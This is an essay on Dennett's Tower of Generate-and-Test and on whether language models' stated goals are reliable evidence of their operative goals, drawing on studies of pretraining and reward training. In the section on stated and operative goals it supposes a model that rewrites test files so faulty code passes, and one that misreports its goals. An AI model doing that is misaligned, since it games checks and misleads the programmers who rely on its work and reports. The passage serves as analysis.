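# Language models as inheritors of human thinking tools, and whether their stated goals can be trusted as evidence

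## What are Dennett's four kinds of creature, and why might a language model be an odd case?

The Tower of Generate-and-Test is a simplified ranking of minds by how they produce behaviors and select among them. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named it in his 1994 lecture *The Role of Language in Intelligence*. Creatures at the bottom behave as natural selection built them to. Those on the second level learn from reward, those on the third try actions out in an internal model before performing them, and those at the top also think with tools taken from their culture, above all words. Human beings are at the top, and on Dennett's account they still have the abilities of the lower levels.

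Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants, seem to have gained these abilities in a different order. Developers first train them on a vast amount of human writing, so they pick up words and patterns of reasoning at the start. Learning from reward comes later and in varying amounts, and researchers disagree about how far the models plan using anything like an internal model of the world. This order is relevant to how far we can trust a model's statement that it wants to be helpful, or that it would never deceive a user, as evidence of what it will do.

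### The Tower, level by level

Generate-and-test means producing candidates, testing them, and keeping the ones that pass. Natural selection is the original case, and Dennett thought the same pattern had to recur inside any creature that learns. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, traces the idea to a paper Dennett wrote in the 1970s about the "law of effect", the psychologist Edward Thorndike's principle that animals repeat successful behaviors and abandon unsuccessful ones. The location of the test and the consequences of failing it change from one level of the Tower to the next. An unfamiliar food illustrates this (the example is not Dennett's), since some foods kill and the eater often can't tell which.

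A Darwinian creature is an organism whose behavior natural selection has fixed. When a larva lands on a kind of leaf its ancestors never met, its wiring determines whether it eats. If the leaf is poisonous, the larvae that eat it die, and those that happen to dislike its smell leave offspring. After enough generations the species avoids the leaf, although no individual has learned anything. Such behavior can still look clever. Dennett's favorite example came from experiments on beavers, which hate the sound of running water. When the experimenter played recordings of it through loudspeakers, the beavers covered the loudspeakers with mud.

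Some organisms have a design that events can adjust during their own lives. Dennett called them Skinnerian creatures, after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, because they try actions and repeat those that brought a reward. They need built-in reinforcers, such as a liking for sweetness or a dislike of nausea, that happen to favor useful actions. A rat that nibbles a strange food and feels sick will avoid that food next time. The rat can learn this within its own lifetime, but only by risking its body, and a sufficiently poisonous mushroom would kill it on the first try.

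Popperian creatures avoid this problem by testing actions in an internal model and discarding the worst options before acting. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this arrangement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Such an animal might notice that a new berry resembles one that made it ill, expect the same result, and leave it uneaten. Dennett said that this "inner environment" must contain a good deal of information about the outer one, or its predictions would be worthless. But it can't be a literal replica (he joked about a little stove in the head, hot enough to burn a little finger). He also quoted the computer scientist John Holland, who pointed out that besides preventing disasters, an internal model lets an agent make moves now whose advantage appears only several moves later.

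Gregorian creatures are at the top, and their internal model also draws on tools that their culture has designed. For example, a traveler finds a root she doesn't recognize, and a local tells her that it is bitter cassava, which is poisonous raw but safe after careful soaking and cooking. Neither she nor her ancestors had to discover this. The local may not know why the soaking works. Dennett himself pointed out that culture carries information that no individual has ever fully understood.

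Dennett then added one more step, science, in which people use language to generate and test ideas deliberately and in public. He thought all the earlier kinds of generate-and-test happen haphazardly. In science, a chemist publishes a claim about what makes the root poisonous, and other chemists look for the mistake.

### Scissors and words

The top level is named after the British psychologist Richard Gregory, who used scissors as an example. Scissors are a result of intelligence, since someone had to work out how two blades on a pivot should meet. Gregory pointed out that they also give intelligence to whoever uses them. A child with scissors can make a clean cut at the first attempt without having to work out the design. Gregory called the information in such a design potential intelligence, and the smart moves it makes possible kinetic intelligence, by analogy with potential and kinetic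 energy. On this view, a better designed tool contains more information, and its user gains more from it.

Dennett uses chimpanzees as a modest animal example. Some groups fish for termites with prepared sticks, while others live among termites and never do. Recognizing and maintaining a tool takes some intelligence, and a chimpanzee that gets the stick from its group gains an ability that an equally bright chimpanzee elsewhere lacks.

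Gregory also counted words as tools, which he called mind-tools. A mind-tool is any culturally transmitted aid to thought, such as a word, a counting system or a method of checking a proof. The word "poisonous", for example, sorts mushrooms, berries and roots by a property that people can't see and wouldn't want to rediscover for themselves, and they can use it without knowing any chemistry. Dennett thought that language also gives people something to examine. A sentence about yesterday's mistake doesn't change, so its author can go back over it at any pace and in any order, much as a scientist can study a splash using high-speed photography. He also found it plausible that people hold long projects together by reminding and exhorting themselves in words, although the psychologist Merlin Donald had argued that thinking without language can be remarkably sophisticated.

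A speaker can use a word well before understanding it. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) insisted that this is as true of adults as of babbling infants. On his account, people start using words, gradually notice that they are using them, and come to understand them through practice. If he was right, fluent use of a word is weak evidence that any kind of speaker understands it.

### Each level contains the ones below

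The levels of the Tower are nested. Dennett introduced Skinnerian creatures as a "subset of Darwinian creatures" and Gregorian creatures as a "sub-sub-subset". A Gregorian creature is therefore also Skinnerian and Popperian, so it adds its tools to a mind that can already learn from reward and look ahead. The traveler with the cassava has been sick before and can picture eating the root and what would follow, so she can connect the word "poisonous" to both. This fits Dennett's remark that new words have to be anchored in a mind that evolution has already shaped.

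Godfrey-Smith says that Dennett mostly, though perhaps not always, wrote as if the categories excluded one another. But Dennett's 1994 wording is clearly nested, and Godfrey-Smith himself prefers nested categories, so the nested reading is the better one to use.

Godfrey-Smith asks whether the levels must come in this order. He calls a structure tower-like when one mechanism must evolve before another, or at least always does. He adds a stage below the Skinnerian one for creatures capable of classical conditioning, the kind of learning in which Pavlov's dogs came to expect food at the sound of a bell. He then checks the order against a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates. Bees, crabs and crickets can learn from the consequences of their actions. Spiders, wasps and a nematode worm with 302 neurons can be classically conditioned, but the review lists no reports of their learning from consequences.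 Taken at face value, the animals that learn from consequences are a strict subset of those capable of classical conditioning, as a tower requires. Godfrey-Smith treats this evidence cautiously, because a missing report may only mean that nobody ran the right experiment, and some specialists doubt that the two kinds of learning can be told apart.

Dennett's nesting of the four kinds describes how minds like ours came about. Even if every animal with the later abilities also has the earlier ones, an engineer might not have to build them in that order. Evolution adds abilities to bodies that already have to survive, whereas an engineer can start with human writing.

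Dennett did not want anyone to take the four kinds too literally. When the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck pressed him on how a lineage gets from one level to the next, he admitted that he had skimped on this and wrote that all four creatures are "just cartoons or caricatures of actual kinds of minds". He then sketched some cases between the Skinnerian and the Popperian. In a rudimentary Popperian creature, an option might arouse an immediate feeling, a sort of good or bad smell, which ranks it before the creature has tried it. His main example was the Garcia effect, in which a rat that falls ill after eating something learns to avoid that taste from a single experience. The rat with the strange food therefore belongs somewhat above the Skinnerian level. It behaves rather as if it had consulted a model of what is poisonous, but Dennett judged that it has only a crude substitute for one, and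 that an experimenter can easily trick it because it relies so mindlessly on the association.

So a creature can partly reach a level. This is especially relevant to artificial systems, where asking how much a system plans, and in which situations, is likely to be more useful than asking whether it plans.

### How developers make a language model

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, gives the example "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy", which the model has to continue. The pieces are called tokens and are usually words or parts of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. High-performing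 models have billions of parameters and repeat this process over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it, so Sejnowski (2022), in *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test*, describes the models as self-supervised. To write, a model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

During pretraining, the model does nothing that has consequences. It gets a vast number of corrections, but each concerns text that someone else has already written. In the food example, this is like reading many cookbooks, toxicology papers and accounts of bad meals without ever eating.

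A model fresh from pretraining continues text in whatever voice the text suggests. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce five more questions, as if the text were an exam. Developers therefore use post-training to turn the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. They train it on examples of good answers. They also collect ratings of its own answers, from people or other models, and apply reinforcement learning, which makes actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed them. *Are Transformer LLMs Minds?* gives ChatGPT as an example of a model trained this way on top of the more standard methods. Developers also reward models for solving math and programming problems whose answers a program can check, and for completing tasks that take many steps. One result is a persona, a character that the model reliably produces, such as a helpful and polite assistant.

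Post-training is partly Skinnerian, but it comes last. Animals learn from reward before they have any language, whereas a language model can already discuss reward learning at length when post-training begins.

Other designs would keep Dennett's order by giving the mind tools to a system that gets its other abilities from elsewhere. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, start with agents that act in an environment, learn from reward and set their own goals, and propose to immerse them in human language and culture. The acting agent would draw on a language model as a store of culture. They cite Dennett for his view that exposure to language can reorganize a brain, something like installing new software on old hardware, but not for the Tower. Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* explores language models as a source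 of inner speech within a larger system, not as complete minds.

### Stated goals and operative goals

A current model can probably name the traveler's root, explain the poison and give a recipe, though no root has ever made the model ill. In *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, Wallis (2026) draws a similar contrast, building on the work of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. He thinks language models capture "cultural intelligence" from their training data but miss the bodily side of being human, and he suggests that models have thought glue on pizza was a good idea because they have never tasted glue. This is conjecture, since a system that had merely copied a joke from a web page would have made the same mistake. Wallis also holds that the models do a "primitive" kind of thinking, in which they predict sequences of activities without any model of things in the world, so he would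 probably not agree that they have only the top of the Tower.

In Dennett's strict sense, something with words but none of the lower levels would not be a Gregorian creature, any more than a library is. A more neutral description is that language models may reverse the usual pattern, with many mind tools but with the lower levels (learning from reward and planning with an internal model) missing, weak or acquired later.

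This could matter most for goals. A stated goal is what a model says it wants, values or would do. An operative goal is the outcome that its behavior is organized to bring about, if there is one. Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair a faulty program. The model replies that it aims to make the program work correctly, then edits the code until all the automatic tests pass. Nobody can tell yet whether its operative goal is a correct program or passing tests, because the same actions serve both. Now suppose the model can also edit the test files, and it rewrites a test so that the faulty program passes. If it does this repeatedly, in differently arranged projects and against instructions, passing the tests looks like its operative goal, and its stated goal was wrong.

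The model could have made the statement without lying. It might have produced the sentence human programmers usually write in that situation, with nothing connecting the sentence to whatever drives its editing. It might also have no operative goal. If its behavior shifts with small changes in the wording of the request, there is no steady outcome for its statements to match. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, considers it an open question whether such machines have beliefs, desires and intentions at all.

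### The argument

Put together, these pieces give an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models inherit mind tools from human text, including the words in which people state their goals.
2. They lack the lower rungs, or have them only weakly.
3. In people, the lower rungs tie what a person says to what that person pursues.
4. So a model's stated goals are unreliable evidence of its operative goals.

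Dennett never made this argument, and no academic author appears to have made all of it, though others have discussed parts of it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, discuss grounding (the connection between a word and what it is about), internal models of the world and the transmission of cultural knowledge. Rothschild treats language models as a large-scale test of Dennett's 1996 suggestion that minds with and without language may differ so much that we should not use the same word for both. The Tower itself appears mainly in *Born at the Top*, a blog post signed by an AI agent, Damon. Dennett did apply generate-and-test to AI at a workshop described in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), but he proposed that machines generate candidate solutions and people select among them.

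The conclusion also has support that doesn't depend on evolution. A chapter of the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws on the debate over whether models can introspect to explain why their self-reports are weak evidence. A reader could accept (4) on those grounds and reject everything above it.

The premises need separate tests. Premise (1) is about what models have extracted from text. Premise (2) is about training and internal mechanism, and whether it is true can change between model generations as developers add more reinforcement learning. Premise (3) is about human psychology, so no experiment on a language model could establish it.

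Another problem is that (4) does not follow from the three premises. Even if all three are true and models lack the tie between stated goals and actions that people have, models might have a different one. Post-training could reward a model both for stating a certain goal and for acting on it, until the two go together as dependably as they do in people, or more so. Conversely, a model with strong reward learning and good planning could still misreport its goals if one set of rewards shaped what it said in conversation and another shaped how it acted. Researchers therefore need to test (4) directly by comparing what models say about their goals with what the same models then do.

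## Which thinking tools do language models take from human text?

Premise (1) is that language models inherit mind tools from human text. In one sense this is obviously true, since a model can describe almost any counting system or method of proof that people have written about. But describing a method is different from being able to use it, and the premise is only interesting if models can do both. A test of the premise therefore has to distinguish between the facts in a text, the methods the text demonstrates, and the ability to apply a method to something new.

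### One puzzle, three things to learn from it

Countdown is a number puzzle from a television game show. The player combines a few given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4, and the target is 32.

A text might just state that (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. A reader who memorizes this can solve only this puzzle.

A text might instead contain a worked trace, which is a record of somebody using a method. For example, somebody trying to make 32 using each of 3, 4, 25 and 30 once might write, "30 + 4 is 34, and taking away 3 gives 31. That is one short and leaves 25 unused, so I'll start again. 32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers have to make 8. 30 − 25 is 5, and adding 3 gives 8. To check, 8 × 4 is 32, with nothing left over."

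A reader might also learn to use the method on new puzzles, where the memorized answer to the earlier one doesn't help. Given 50, 46, 2 and 7 and a target of 42, such a reader can notice that 42 is 6 × 7 and look for a way to make 6 (50 − 46 + 2).

A good imitation of the wording a skill leaves in text is easy to mistake for the skill itself. A student who has noticed that solutions to hard problems contain the words "let me check" may write those words without checking anything. The student has the skill only if the checks tend to catch mistakes and lead to a different attempt. This mistake is more likely with language models, because pretraining trains them to produce the wording that people would have used.

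### Tracing a model's answers to its reading

Researchers can study what a model learned from a document by estimating how its answers would change if the document had counted for more or less in training. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two versions of Cohere's Command R model, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each version 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as the value of (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of the line through two points.

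The exact method would be to remove one document, retrain the whole model, and compare. Nobody can afford to do that millions of times, so Ruis and colleagues used an estimate called an influence function:

$$I_f(x) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^T H^{-1} \nabla L(x, \theta^*)$$

Here θ* is the trained model's parameters, L(x, θ*) is its prediction error on document x, and f is how probable it makes a given answer. H describes how the total training error curves as the parameters change. Roughly, −H⁻¹∇L is the direction in which the parameters would shift if document x had a little more weight, and multiplying by ∇f gives the document's score, which is the effect of that shift on the answer's probability. A high score means the document made the answer more probable. The researchers scored 5 million documents from the pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens, and ranked them for every question.

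The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Missing answers don't fully explain these low figures, because when the researchers searched part of the sample, they found intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500.

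Documents that showed how to do the calculation ranked highly instead. For the slope questions, these included textbook problems and JavaScript code that computes (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). At least one such document was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others that used different numbers, while each factual question mostly depended on its own set of documents. This pattern was mostly absent for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, though Ruis and colleagues found that the formatting of the steps explained part of the pattern.

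This looks like a skill, since the models applied a procedure from many documents to numbers that those documents did not contain. However, the sample was a small part of the training data, so the documents that mattered most for reasoning could have been rare ones outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for problems as common as subtracting and multiplying small numbers, but they describe their work as evidence and not proof, which seems right. They also ignored the influence of later fine-tuning and chose tasks that the models already got right at least 80% of the time. A document's influence on one question tended to carry over to other questions of the same type, but mostly not to questions of other types. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can pick up a formula and use it, but little evidence about more general habits of thought.

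### Checking and backtracking

Checking and backtracking are more general tools than a slope formula, because they help people use their other tools well. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied them after noticing that two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, responded very differently to the same training. Both were poor at the game Countdown at first. After 250 steps of reinforcement learning on it, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

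Gandhi and colleagues suspected that the difference came from four habits, all present in the worked trace above. Noticing that 31 is one short is verification, and starting again is backtracking. Reasoning from 32 to 8 × 4 is backward chaining, or working back from the desired result, and deciding to make 8 first is subgoal setting. They had another language model label the outputs and found that, before any reward training, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama. A 70-billion-parameter Llama showed them more often than the smaller Llama but still seldom backtracked.

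Two models from different developers differ in many ways, so this comparison alone could not show that the habits mattered. The researchers therefore trained Llama briefly on worked Countdown traces that displayed the habits, which they called priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen. When they primed it with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text as long as the real traces, its score stayed at about 30 to 35%, so having room to write more was evidently not enough.

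They also primed Llama with traces that showed the habits but reached wrong answers, and it improved as much as it did with correct traces. So the benefit can't have come from learning which combinations work. This result separates method from content more clearly than any other in the two sets of experiments.

After training on the traces, Llama still needed practice to become skilled. When the priming data included all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking while the other two faded. Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behavior that already appears in successful attempts, but results from one game can't settle how far reward training can add new abilities.

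It is less clear how much of this came from human writing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, wrote the priming traces, so any inheritance from human authors was indirect. The researchers also looked at 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text and found that verification and backtracking were infrequent. That is not very surprising, as people usually publish the solution and leave out the false starts.

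In a further experiment that addressed this more directly, the researchers selected documents containing the habits from OpenWebMath, one of the collections, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as a question, some thoughts and an answer. They trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of this material, then on Countdown with reinforcement learning, and it matched Qwen. Llama improved much less after training on an equal amount of rewritten text with few of the habits. The habits thus carried over from general mathematics to a number game. The rewriting was meant to preserve the content of the originals, but the larger Qwen model could have made the habits more explicit than they were in the original text.

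These findings come from two small models and one game, and the researchers expect other habits to matter in programming or creative writing. Later papers have used their categories. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) uses them as a baseline for telling reasoning models apart, and *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) instructs its classifier to count a step as backtracking only if it "reverses course". This suggests the labels are convenient, but labeling a model's steps doesn't test whether the habits cause it to improve.

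The labels can also miss checking that a model doesn't put into words. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it mostly stopped doing so, but it was still checking, because it tried one combination after another until it found the right answer. Conversely, the wrong-answer traces contained the language of careful checking but ended in mistakes. Anyone judging whether a model checks its work should therefore look at what it does after an error as well as what it writes about it.

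### Does the model use the tools, or only pass them on?

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and think it is a mistake to look for a thinker in them. On their account, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and letter writers, and with the workers who rated the model's answers, through a machine that summarizes and recombines what those people wrote.

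Farrell and colleagues do not think this makes the models unimportant, since print and markets changed whole societies. But they contrast such technologies with the people who use them. People perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their ideas as evidence comes in, and invent new goals. The researchers see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not do the same, but they say that large models don't, and that making them bigger will not change this.

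In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes that language models have learned nearly all of the formulas, templates and stereotypes of our traditions. He borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to an individual and dies with its owner, and intellect, which is intelligence that a community has stored in shared forms. Barzun's example is the alphabet, which millions of people can learn even though they could never have invented it. Shalizi thinks that the models give us access to stored intellect. He denies that they reason or plan, and he thinks worrying that they will become uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogs.

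In the most recent statement, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) call it a "category error" to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They describe the models as coarse-grainings, simplified representations that keep some features of a complicated thing and discard the rest. A price is a coarse-graining of the costs of production in the same way. They also point out that a finished model doesn't necessarily optimize anything just because an optimizing program adjusted its parameters during training.

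On this view, a language model passes mind tools from authors to users but does not use them itself. Experiments support part of this. Shalizi mentions influence functions as a way to trace the relationship between a model's user and the authors in its training data. Ruis and colleagues used them to find such authors, including whoever wrote the JavaScript code for calculating slopes.

But they also found that the models had learned how to get an answer as well as what the answer was. A card catalog can direct someone to a book about slopes, but it can't calculate the slope for a new pair of points. Shalizi replies that the models smooth over their data, treating unfamiliar contexts as similar to familiar ones, which is why they can respond sensibly to new prompts. That may well be how they do it. But if smoothing makes a model carry out the right procedure on new numbers, the model is still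 using the procedure in at least a modest sense.

His description is also a better fit for a model that has only been pretrained than for one that has had reward training. He describes systems that try to reproduce the distribution of text in their training data, and he acknowledges in a footnote that reinforcement learning from human feedback deliberately departs from this aim to some extent. When Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama on Countdown, the reward depended on whether the model solved the puzzle, not on whether a person would have written the solution that way.

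### Heyes on grist and mills

In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that culture shapes how people think as well as what they think. She compares beliefs and techniques to grist, and the mechanisms that process them to mills, and says that people inherit both through social interaction. Her plainest example is reading. Writing is only five or six thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have given us specialized mechanisms for reading, but literate adults have such mechanisms because they were taught to read.

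Heyes extends this to imitation, language and understanding other minds, which is much more controversial. She acknowledges that most researchers on both sides of the debate about human evolution assume that genes supply the mechanisms people use to learn from one another. In one experiment she cites as evidence on imitation, people practiced making a movement while watching a robot make a similar one. Afterward, they imitated robots as readily as they imitated people. This result is easier to explain if imitation depends on learned associations than if it is an instinct.

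Heyes's theory leaves open the possibility that a general learning system, given enough cultural material, will build some mills (methods) as well as store grist (content). Gandhi and colleagues' results point that way, since verification and backtracking are ways of handling a problem, and Llama could learn them from traces with wrong answers. The slope formula is closer to what Heyes would call a technique. I think the experiments favor the view that models take methods from text as well as content, at least in elementary mathematics.

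They don't show that models acquire methods as children do. Heyes argues that children build their own version of a mechanism, rather than receiving it whole from someone else. They do this over years of demonstrations, instructions and feedback, using general abilities that they largely share with other animals, such as learning from reward. Pretraining provides a huge number of demonstrations but no teacher who responds to what the model does. The priming followed by reward training that worked for Llama is a little more like schooling, because the model had to try the method and got feedback on the result.

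Human skills can also be narrow. Heyes describes people who learned a sequence of key presses by watching someone else's fingers. They could reproduce it with their fingers in the same positions, but not with their hands crossed or with their thumbs. They had still learned something. Similarly, the narrow transfer that Ruis and colleagues found shows a limit to what their models learned, but it doesn't show that the models were only retrieving.

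These results are not evidence for or against a model having goals of its own. The experimenters chose the target number and the reward, and a system could use borrowed methods very competently on problems that other people set. The results therefore don't contradict the claim by Farrell and colleagues that large models are not self-motivated agents, even if Shalizi's stronger claim that they don't reason looks doubtful.

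### Copybots and Storybots

Something may use a cultural tool and still not be a Gregorian creature. The roboticist Alan Winfield and the psychologist Susan Blackmore ran into this problem with machines much simpler than language models. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (Winfield and Blackmore 2021) describes their Copybots, small wheeled robots that watch one another's movements through a camera and imitate them. The copies are imperfect, so the movements change as they spread. In one run, a robot traced a triangle with sides of 15 centimeters, and another copied it badly, as an angular figure of eight. The mistake was then copied accurately twice, and the figure of eight came to dominate the robots' memories.

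The Copybots have a tradition of sorts, which they pass on by imitation. But Winfield and Blackmore don't classify them as Gregorian, because they have no internal model and can't predict the results of performing the movements they copy. The basic Copybots count only as Darwinian, since their designers selected them from many possible designs. A version that also learns from reward counts as Skinnerian too.

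Other robots in the same program do have an internal model, called a consequence engine. Every half second, it typically generates 30 possible next actions and simulates each one ten seconds into the future. The proposed Storybots would add speech. One robot might say that if it turned left it would hit the wall, and a listening robot would run the same event in its own simulator. Winfield and Blackmore class the Storybots as Gregorian because one robot's words can inform another's internal model.

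Winfield and Blackmore's classification departs from Dennett's nesting, however. The Storybots don't learn from reward, so they would be Popperian and Gregorian without being Skinnerian. Winfield and Blackmore notice this and ask whether robot intelligence has to be built one level at a time. They don't settle the question, but their table already allows for a robot that lacks one level, though not for one that lacks the internal model.

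A language model is harder to classify than any of these robots. Like a Copybot, it learns patterns by imitation, but a Copybot can't adapt a triangle to a new purpose, whereas Command R could adapt the slope formula to new points. It also handles words much better than a Storybot would, though nobody has given it a simulator that uses those words as input. Any internal model it has must have formed during training, and researchers would have to find it in the parameters or infer it from behavior.

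To say that a language model fits the Gregorian level can therefore mean several things. In Dennett's nested sense, the model would need reward learning, an internal model and cultural tools. Winfield and Blackmore would not require reward learning. In the weakest sense, the model only needs to have taken some methods from human culture and be able to apply them to new cases. The experiments with Command R, Qwen and Llama support this weakest claim for elementary mathematics.

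Premise (1) has to use the weakest sense, since premise (2) is that the lower levels are missing or weak. In that sense, (1) is fairly well supported for methods of calculation and checking.

But the premise also covers the words people use to state their goals, which neither Ruis and colleagues nor Gandhi and colleagues tested. Anyone can do the arithmetic in Countdown to see whether the model's checking worked, but there is no answer to look up for a statement about a goal.

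## Do language models learn from the consequences of their own actions?

A model can learn a method from human text without ever having faced consequences for using it badly. Premise (2) is that models lack the lower levels of the Tower or have them only weakly. The first of those levels is the Skinnerian one, learning from reward. For example, a rat that feels sick after a strange meal changes what it eats in future. Whether a language model learns in a similar way depends on the stage of its training.

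### Two training signals

During pretraining, the training program compares the model's predictions with text that somebody has already written. For a text of T tokens, it tries to minimize the next-token loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here y_t is the token that actually comes next, and P_θ is the probability that a model with parameters θ gave it. The loss is small if the model gave each token a high probability, and large if it gave many of them a low probability.

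In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself and gets a score for it. Many methods use a policy gradient, named after the policy, which is a system's way of choosing what to do in each situation. In a simple version, the parameters move in this direction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The task is x, and y is an output the model produced for it. The last term is the direction that would make this output more probable. The training program multiplies this term by the reward r minus a baseline b, often the average reward, and then averages over many outputs (the E at the front).

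Suppose a model attempts a Countdown puzzle eight times and solves it twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and becomes more probable, while each failure gets −0.25 and becomes less probable. If the model had failed all eight times, every weight would be zero and it would have learned nothing from the puzzle.

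Both formulas change the probability the model gives to a text. Pretraining always makes text written by people more probable. Reinforcement learning makes text written by the model more or less probable depending on the result, so it is the only one of the two in which the model learns from the consequences of what it did.

In pretraining, a language model is corrected on its predictions but does not learn from their consequences. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), suggested to the computer scientist Richard Sutton that guessing a token and then being corrected is a kind of reinforcement learning over a very short horizon. Sutton replied that the models learn from training data, which will never be available to them in normal use, and not from experience. Earlier in the interview, he had pointed out that predicting tokens does not influence them. Similarly, a weather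 forecaster who trained on old records would get thousands of corrections, but no forecast would change the next day's weather.

### Sutton's case that the level is missing

Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, thinks language models are the wrong place to start. He argues that they learn what a person would say in a situation, while an animal learns what will happen if it does something. He also thinks the models have no goal, and without a goal there is no right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a system can test a belief by acting on it.

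Patel suggested that imitating people at least gives a model a useful starting point, or prior, for later learning from experience. Sutton rejected this because he thinks something can only be prior knowledge if there is a truth for it to be about. He added that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in AI research, although he could only speculate about why.

Sutton also complains that nothing surprises the models in a way that matters. A model can answer a question about what a user will probably say next, but he claims that it does not change if the user says something else. In another interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objected to the phrase "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual.

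Sutton's account of human learning follows the same order as Dennett's Tower. He pointed out to Patel that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on seal hunting in the Arctic, which takes so many steps that nobody could reason them all out, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but regarded such copying as a small addition to trial and error, and language as "a small veneer on the surface". If he is right, pretraining gives a model this surface layer without the trial-and-error learning that lies beneath it in people.

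Silver and Sutton (2025) make a more limited case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They complain that language models mostly have short conversations and carry little or nothing over from one to the next. They also object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an answer before anyone has acted on it. For example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but somebody who has eaten the cake can report whether it tasted good. They call rewards based on such results grounded, and they argue that a system trained only on prejudgement can't discover strategies its raters don't appreciate.

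However, they think a change may already have begun. AlphaProof, a program for proving theorems, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning with a system that checks proofs. Coding models increasingly learn by running their code and observing the results. In his interview with Patel, Sutton conceded that a model trained on mathematics has, in some way, the goal of finding a proof. He thought this would not extend to the physical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of actions by observing them.

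In a footnote to their paper, Silver and Sutton define reinforcement learning as adapting to experience by trial and error, including adaptation within a conversation, where feedback changes what the model does but not its parameters. By that definition, a model that reads an error message and tries a different repair is learning from the consequences of an action. This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's statement to Patel that models make no changes in response to events. His criticism is much stronger if it concerns lasting changes, because the model's adjustment normally disappears when the conversation ends.

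### Karpathy's ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, also thinks language models are unlike animals, but he is much less troubled by it. In an October 2025 post quoted in escarpment's *speaking with ghosts*, he wrote that researchers are summoning ghosts, made from a statistical distillation of human documents "with some sprinkle on top". He thought further training might gradually make the ghosts more like animals.

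In an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Karpathy explained why he was wary of comparing language models with animals. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, an ability it gets from evolution rather than from learning by reward. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but Karpathy regards pretraining as a "crappy evolution" that they can carry out, and that takes a system to the point where reinforcement learning becomes practical.

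Patel objected that evolution mostly gives animals a way of learning, whereas pretraining gives models knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining gives models both, because they also develop internal procedures for learning from their input, such as examples in the user's request. He suspected that models would do better with fewer memorized facts, because they rely too much on memorization.

Karpathy had also tried something closer to the animal order. At OpenAI, before good language models existed, he worked on agents that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. An agent that presses keys at random almost never completes a task, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. The Countdown puzzle with eight failures had the same problem. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, whose first attempts succeed often enough for them to learn from reward. Artificial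 systems may therefore need to learn language before they can learn from reward at all.

He also doubts that people use much reinforcement learning for intellectual tasks such as solving problems, and thinks it matters mainly for motor skills. He said this offhand and didn't cite experiments, but specialists do disagree about how much of human thought the Skinnerian level explains.

### How far reward training resembles conditioning

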